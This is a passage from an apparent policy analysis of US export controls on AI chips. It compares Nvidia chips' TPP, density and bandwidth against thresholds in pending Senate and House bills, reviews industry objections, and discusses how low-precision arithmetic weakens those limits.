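| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Class in the Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Covered, because of bandwidth |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Covered |
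| B200 | 36,000 | About 22 | 8,000 | Restricted |
| Hypothetical chip, first sold in 2027 | 1,536 | Any below 21 | 4,000 | Covered, because of bandwidth |

The density limit of 21 is 8 percent above the H200's figure, so the drafters seem to have chosen it with that chip in mind, as BIS does. The sale date is a new kind of parameter and is hard to get around. Nvidia responded to earlier rules by designing a new chip, but any new chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more would now be restricted because it is new.

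But the bill's upper class has no bandwidth test, so the hypothetical chip would stay in the lower class even if its maker gave it the B200's memory and released it in 2027. The bill puts a chip built for decode in the same class as the H20, no matter how fast its memory is. The January 2026 BIS rule does better because chips with a DRAM bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s or more do not qualify for its easier review.

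Covered chips would still need a license, and BIS would have to send each proposed license to Congress at least 30 days before approving it. One required certification is that the sale won't harm the American lead in total installed processing power. That test accounts for the number of chips as well as their specifications, which a per-chip threshold can't do.

In June, a House amendment (U.S. House, 2026) used the same TPP, density and bandwidth figures. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's annual defense bill included the act. On December 3, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of chip bills for the final package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that his was the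 last approval needed and that the measures would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has not yet passed the package.

### Objections from industry

Chip companies have long complained that the rules are too complicated. BIS accepted part of this complaint in 2023 and, in response to comments, replaced its ambiguous arithmetic measure with the TPP formula. The revision made the entry more precise but no simpler, because it also added performance density, two tiers and a test of what the maker designed the chip for.

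Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described the trade-off before that revision. In CNAS's *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse*, he said a test based only on computing power would be simpler than looking for the right mix of computing power and interconnect. The article warned that such a test could also catch gaming chips, a market worth $40 billion a year. BIS avoided most of that harm with its gaming exclusion, which is one reason the rule is complicated.

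The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, argued that officials choose thresholds without good data. SIA (2025) called the AI Diffusion rule, a global licensing plan from January 2025, "poorly calibrated" and said it covered mature chips already in use worldwide. The Trump administration abandoned the plan in May 2025. The complaint is partly valid for 3A090 too, whose density test restricts the L4, a 72-watt card.

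The objection that the limits are too complex is weaker when it comes from Nvidia, whose H20 came within 2 percent of the TPP limit. Complexity is a bigger problem for foundries, which don't know the TPP of a customer's chip, and for small exporters without engineers who can calculate density.

Unpredictability is a better argument. Nvidia followed the published rule when it designed the H20 and still lost $4.5 billion when the government changed its position. The new bills could make this worse because both the GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH texts also cover products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those in 3A090 or 4A090. This wording helps BIS stop redesigns that stay below the thresholds but defeat their purpose, but it also means a company can't be sure it may export a chip that is below every threshold. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*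 also criticizes vague terms elsewhere in that bill, which it expects to lead to arbitrary compliance decisions. It adds that buyers will pay less for American chips if another customer can take over their deal at the last minute.

The industry also warns that it will lose revenue to Chinese suppliers. Steinfeld's law article *Chips, China, and Choke Points* (2025) argues that the controls are often counterproductive and risk devastating American chipmakers. American chipmakers have lost sales, but Nvidia has kept growing on demand from elsewhere, and a shortage of HBM has so far kept Huawei from capturing all of those sales.

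### How fast thresholds age

BIS has kept the 4,800 figure since 2022, and the B200's TPP is now 7.5 times that. The widening gap suits the aim of keeping as large a lead as possible.

An unchanged threshold also restricts more ordinary products each year, though this has happened slowly in gaming. The RTX 4080 has a TPP of about 3,100 and its successor, the RTX 5080, about 3,600. At that rate, Nvidia's second-best gaming card would reach 4,800 in about two more generations. A fixed limit also eventually restricts chips that China can make for itself. Huawei's Ascend 910C performs roughly 800 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, for a TPP of about 12,800. Denying China a chip with a TPP of 5,000 now does little except limit how many chips it has, though that number still matters because Huawei is short of HBM.

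A limit on memory goes out of date more slowly than a limit on arithmetic speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that 16-bit arithmetic speed has doubled every 1.44 years, while memory size and bandwidth have doubled every 3.3 to 3.5 years. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows 11-fold in five years, and memory bandwidth grows less than threefold. If BIS had set limits on both in 2023, it would have needed to revisit the arithmetic limit more than twice as often.

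The bills would slow such revisions. The GAIN AI Act would let BIS add parameters only after 36 months, by which time arithmetic speed would have grown more than fourfold. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make BIS wait until 24 months after it and other agencies send Congress a national AI strategy, and a committee of several agencies would then have to approve each change by majority vote.

This delay would mostly prevent BIS from loosening the rules. Both bills automatically cover anything that BIS classifies under 3A090, so BIS could still restrict more chips by amending that entry. The bills' sponsors evidently worry more about an administration that wants to sell chips than about outdated numbers, which is understandable after the H200 decision.

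### 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic

A chip's TPP stays the same if its speed doubles each time the bit length halves. Until recently, Nvidia's chips followed this pattern closely, as the H100's speeds in SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* show. The B300 breaks the pattern:

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion per second) | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits |
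|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 296 | None | 2,368 | 2,368 | None |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | None | 15,824 | 15,832 | None |
| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 |

A chip's TPP is its highest score across bit lengths, so the B300's TPP is 50 percent above the B200's even though the two are equally fast at 16 and 8 bits. The higher TPP does not benefit a customer who trains at 8 bits.

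The choice of number format affects the policy debate because it changes how chips compare. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* estimates that loosening the controls would shrink the gap between the best Nvidia chip and the best exportable one from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. These ratios match a B300 counted at 4 bits, compared first with the H20 and then with the H200. At 16 bits, the gaps would be about 15-fold and 2.3-fold. IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would reduce the American advantage in AI computing power to between 6.7-fold and 1.2-fold, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt 4-bit arithmetic. The H200 has no 4-bit units, so it falls further behind chips that do as the format becomes more useful.

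The shift to fewer bits helps buyers of chips below the limits. A datacenter chip with a TPP just below 2,400 can perform about 150 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 300 trillion at 8 bits or 600 trillion at 4 bits. If developers learn to run a model at 4 bits with little loss of quality, a chip with the same TPP gives them four times as many operations per second as at 16 bits. BIS could count low-precision operations more heavily, but it would then restrict chips for a capability that many programs can't use.

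Shorter numbers also take up less memory and less time to read. Storing the 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight instead of 8 halves the data an H20 has to read for each token, from 70 gigabytes to 35, and cuts the minimum time from 17.5 milliseconds to 8.8. The H20 has no 4-bit arithmetic units, but software can convert the weights to 8 bits after the chip has read them. Engineers already use shorter formats to fit large models in memory. The 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need 1,600 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, but it ran on a server with eight 141-gigabyte H20s, which hold 1,128 gigabytes in total, so the server must have stored most of the weights at fewer than 8 bits.

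Lower precision weakens a memory bandwidth limit in the same way. A chip with 1,400 gigabytes per second of bandwidth can produce 40 tokens per second from the 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, which is twice as many as at 8 bits and close to the 48 an H100 produces at 8 bits.
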